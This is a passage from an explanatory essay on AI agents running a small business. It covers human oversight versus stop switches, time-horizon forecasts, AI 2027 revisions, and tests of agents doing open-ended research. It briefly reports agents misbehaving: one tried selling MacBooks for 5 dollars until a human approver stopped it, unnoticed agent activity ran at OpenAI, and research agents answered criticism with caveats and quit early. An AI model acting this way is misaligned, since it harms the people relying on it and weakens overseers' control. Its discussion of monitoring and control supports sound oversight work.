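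The nuclear example supports human checking where one error could be catastrophic and a person has independent evidence to check against. It gives much weaker support for checking a booking service, where an error might cost a few hundred dollars. But even there, a founder gains very little from an agent that nobody can stop, because a stop switch has almost no downside until someone uses it.

Andon Labs takes the opposite position and calls the safety provided by humans in the loop a mirage. The research on attention supports part of this. A person who approves 200 requests a day provides little safety, may believe they provide a lot, and gives everyone else the same false impression. If companies are going to remove these people anyway because they slow the work down, it makes sense to find out early what happens without them.

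Andon Labs' own trials are evidence against the stronger claim, though. A person who had to approve purchases stopped an agent from selling MacBooks for 5 dollars each. That person didn't need to understand the agent's reasoning or watch it all day, because the price was absurd and the request arrived before the laptop left. This supports placing people at simple checks before irreversible steps, and gives no reason to remove them all.

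Others, including Anthropic, think people can steer agents without inspecting every step. Anthropic's experienced users seem to work this way, as do the engineers at Cursor, whose only control over their browser project, once it had started, was to stop it. Business owners have long done the same. A restaurant owner reads the accounts, listens to complaints and closes the kitchen if customers fall ill, without watching every dish.

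The comparison holds only if the owner gets honest information from outside the kitchen. In July, the agents' activity was visible in OpenAI's systems for weeks, but nobody put the evidence together and saw a reason to stop. The founder of a booking service would have even less evidence if all the sales figures, customer messages and test results came through the agent. They would need their own bank login, a few salon owners who will answer the phone, and perhaps a second agent from another company to check the records. With those sources and a daily spending cap, a founder could probably rely on a stop switch for a business this small. If the agent could harm people who never agreed to the experiment, or do damage faster than anyone could notice, the switch would be much too weak, and the founder would need to approve the dangerous actions in advance or leave them out of the project.

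## Forecasts and how they compare with the record

A founder who doesn't trust the agents of 2026 with 20,000 dollars could wait for better ones. Forecasters estimate how long that might take by extending the trend in time horizons, modelling how much AI speeds up AI research, or asking experts. Most of their forecasts are about AI research, the work AI companies most want to automate, and hardly any are about running a business.

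### Extending the time-horizon trend

Late in 2026 the best agents had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, and it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, or about 5.6 doublings. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year about 20 months after METR's November 2026 update, in July 2028.

METR has published several estimates of the doubling time, and the date depends heavily on which one continues:

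| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Year-long tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend from 2024 | April 2028 |
| 3.6 months | The latest estimate | July 2028 |
| 131 days | METR's trend from 2023 | November 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's original trend, 2019 to 2025 | March 2030 |

An error in the starting point matters less. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error that would put the true horizon a factor of 2.3 above or below the estimate, which would move the date by only about four months.

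The calculation also needs several assumptions:

- The trend holds for tasks far longer than any that METR can measure well.
- Each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian found that this was not true of shorter tasks.
- Success half the time is enough. If b in METR's curve is 1, reaching 80% takes two more doublings, or about seven months.
- Progress on software that a program can check carries over to other work.
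- No company or government deliberately slows development.

Even a perfect trend wouldn't show when agents could replace people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was using, that change brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

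### AI 2027 and its revisions

All three work at the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The writers later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the predicted 18 billion. The speed-up of AI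 research, on which the rest of the scenario depends, was behind schedule.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The project defines this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) appeared less than three months later, and all of its contributors now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, which would cover nearly everything in the booking service.

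METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the original scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Their simple extrapolations have the superhuman researcher arriving between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives a median arrival date of February 2027.

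Changing a forecast after being this surprised is reasonable, but the agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks. Several of them rely on data from Anthropic, including its staff's reports of how much AI helps them, and outsiders can't see most of METR's key evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

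Other forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that agents might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours at that point. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which now looks too low. Cotra made software engineering forecasts in January 2026 and considered them much too conservative a month later.

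Surveys of experts about agents are scarce. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a forecasting survey about 2025 whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half, so their error on the benchmark is not a reliable guide to their error on revenue.

### How much faster research could become

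METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. Computing power still contributes 0.5, so algorithms must contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5, which is three times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
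2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. That is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

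Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits, but such self-reports are weak evidence. The estimate is also sensitive to the weight given to labour in the second step. If that weight is 0.7 instead of 0.5, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 3.7 times as much labour, not 6.3 times.

If better AI speeds up researchers, who then build still better AI, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes two conclusions that people tend to conflate. Davidson thinks METR's report strongly supports the first, that AI will soon automate AI research, but sees only moderate support for the second, that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence, even with a fixed amount of computing power.

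Runaway acceleration requires better AI to supply much more research labour, that labour to produce much more research, and that research to make AI much better. Davidson is most confident about the first step. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A shortage hasn't prevented the recent speed-up but could limit a larger one. Even without runaway acceleration, Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast, which would probably matter to someone waiting to order a booking service.

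A single jump in ability can also look like the start of a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that it also fits a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. According to another user's post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a similar rise occurred at OpenAI because the company had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and then benefited from two years of human research at once. That kind of gain would not repeat every year.

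OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and reports "strong progress" towards this. If the 3.6-month trend continues, agents would by then succeed half the time at tasks of about 870 hours, or more than five months of work. But a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because the company chooses what counts as meeting it. The planned researcher would also work under human supervision, so reaching the target would not mean that a person could supply only a goal and a budget.

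### The gap between benchmarks and office work

Ramez Naam, a futurist known for early predictions about solar power and batteries, had already argued against fast self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). For his November comparison with OpenAI's and Google's own data, he took models' scores on Epoch AI's index, converted them into METR time horizons at 80% success, and divided these by the companies' internal figures:

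| Source of the predicted horizon | Compared with OpenAI's figure | Compared with Google's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores converted into METR horizons | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

If OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on 12-minute tasks, a ratio of 33 means that the benchmarks predicted more than six hours.

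If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would only delay the forecast dates by about 18 months, or five doublings at the recent rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening as OpenAI's internal horizon falls further behind the forecasts. If growth on real work stays slow, we can learn little about when agents could do that work by extending METR's trend.

Naam's critics object that Epoch's index might not be the ideal measure. Naam does use horizons estimated from the index instead of measured ones, but the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to explain the whole gap. The critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This is unlikely because Anthropic's public models score about the same as OpenAI's on the index, but Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on its internal work.

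The third reply is that some of the tasks researchers give to agents are impossible, which greatly reduces the length of task at which an agent can reach 80% success. Suppose an agent has a 40-hour horizon on METR's curve, with b equal to 1, so it completes 80% of 10-hour tasks. If 19% of requests are impossible, it has to complete almost 99% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on tasks of about half an hour. Impossible tasks could therefore explain most of the gap in Naam's calculation. However, the same agent would still complete about 75% of three-hour requests, and OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so something else must also be making them fail.

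The figures differ partly because METR's tasks come with clear instructions, while a busy researcher's requests often don't. Researchers also tend to give better agents harder work, which can make the internal horizon seem to grow more slowly than it does. This weakens Naam's claim about growth more than it weakens the evidence for the gap, and OpenAI could test for it by giving each new model the same old requests. The internal figure is the better guide for a founder, whose instructions will probably be even vaguer than a researcher's.

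### Open-ended research with a budget

Sayash Kapoor's doubts concern work whose success nobody can judge quickly. He and Arvind Narayanan describe a direct test in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for models and computing power, which is close to setting only a goal and a budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

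The reviewers rejected both papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. The agents requested AI reviews, which included many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made, but responded mostly by adding caveats. Both stopped with hours left and less than half of their model budget spent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it.

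Two papers are a tiny sample. The full paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan disclose that they were already known as sceptics of explosive AI progress, and they recruited collaborators who don't all share their view. Agents have also improved since. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 score "borderline above the bar" when METR asks them to design tests of AI, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

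If agents remain weak at open-ended work, that will limit how much their other strengths can achieve. For example, making 70% of AI research a hundred times faster would make the whole process only about 3.3 times faster if the rest didn't speed up. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether AI progress requires open-ended work, but finding out what salon owners will pay for is certainly open-ended.

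### What to look for in 2027

Several measurements could show within a year which side's forecast is more accurate. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold, to 400 hours, by November 2027. If it doubles every seven months, as it did earlier, it will reach about 130 hours.

| Observation by late 2027 | Favours the faster forecasts | Favours the sceptics |
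|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 400 hours or more | 130 hours or less |
| OpenAI's internal 80% horizon | About 2 hours, which is also tenfold growth | Still under half an hour |
| OpenAI's successes on tasks of four to eight hours | Most need no human intervention | More than half still need it |
| Agents' papers on open-ended questions | The original researchers accept several | They reject nearly all for the same reasons |
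| Anthropic's rate of progress | It keeps rising | It falls back after one jump |
| Businesses started by agents | Several make a profit over some months, after paying for the model | Nearly all lose money |

METR's horizon could reach 400 hours, as forecast, while OpenAI's internal horizon stays under half an hour. The trend forecast would then be right, and so would Naam's claim that benchmark gains don't carry over to ordinary work.

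Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause, but their forecast for 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown. If companies do pause, a missed date would not show that the forecast was wrong. How well existing agents do on new kinds of work would be better evidence.
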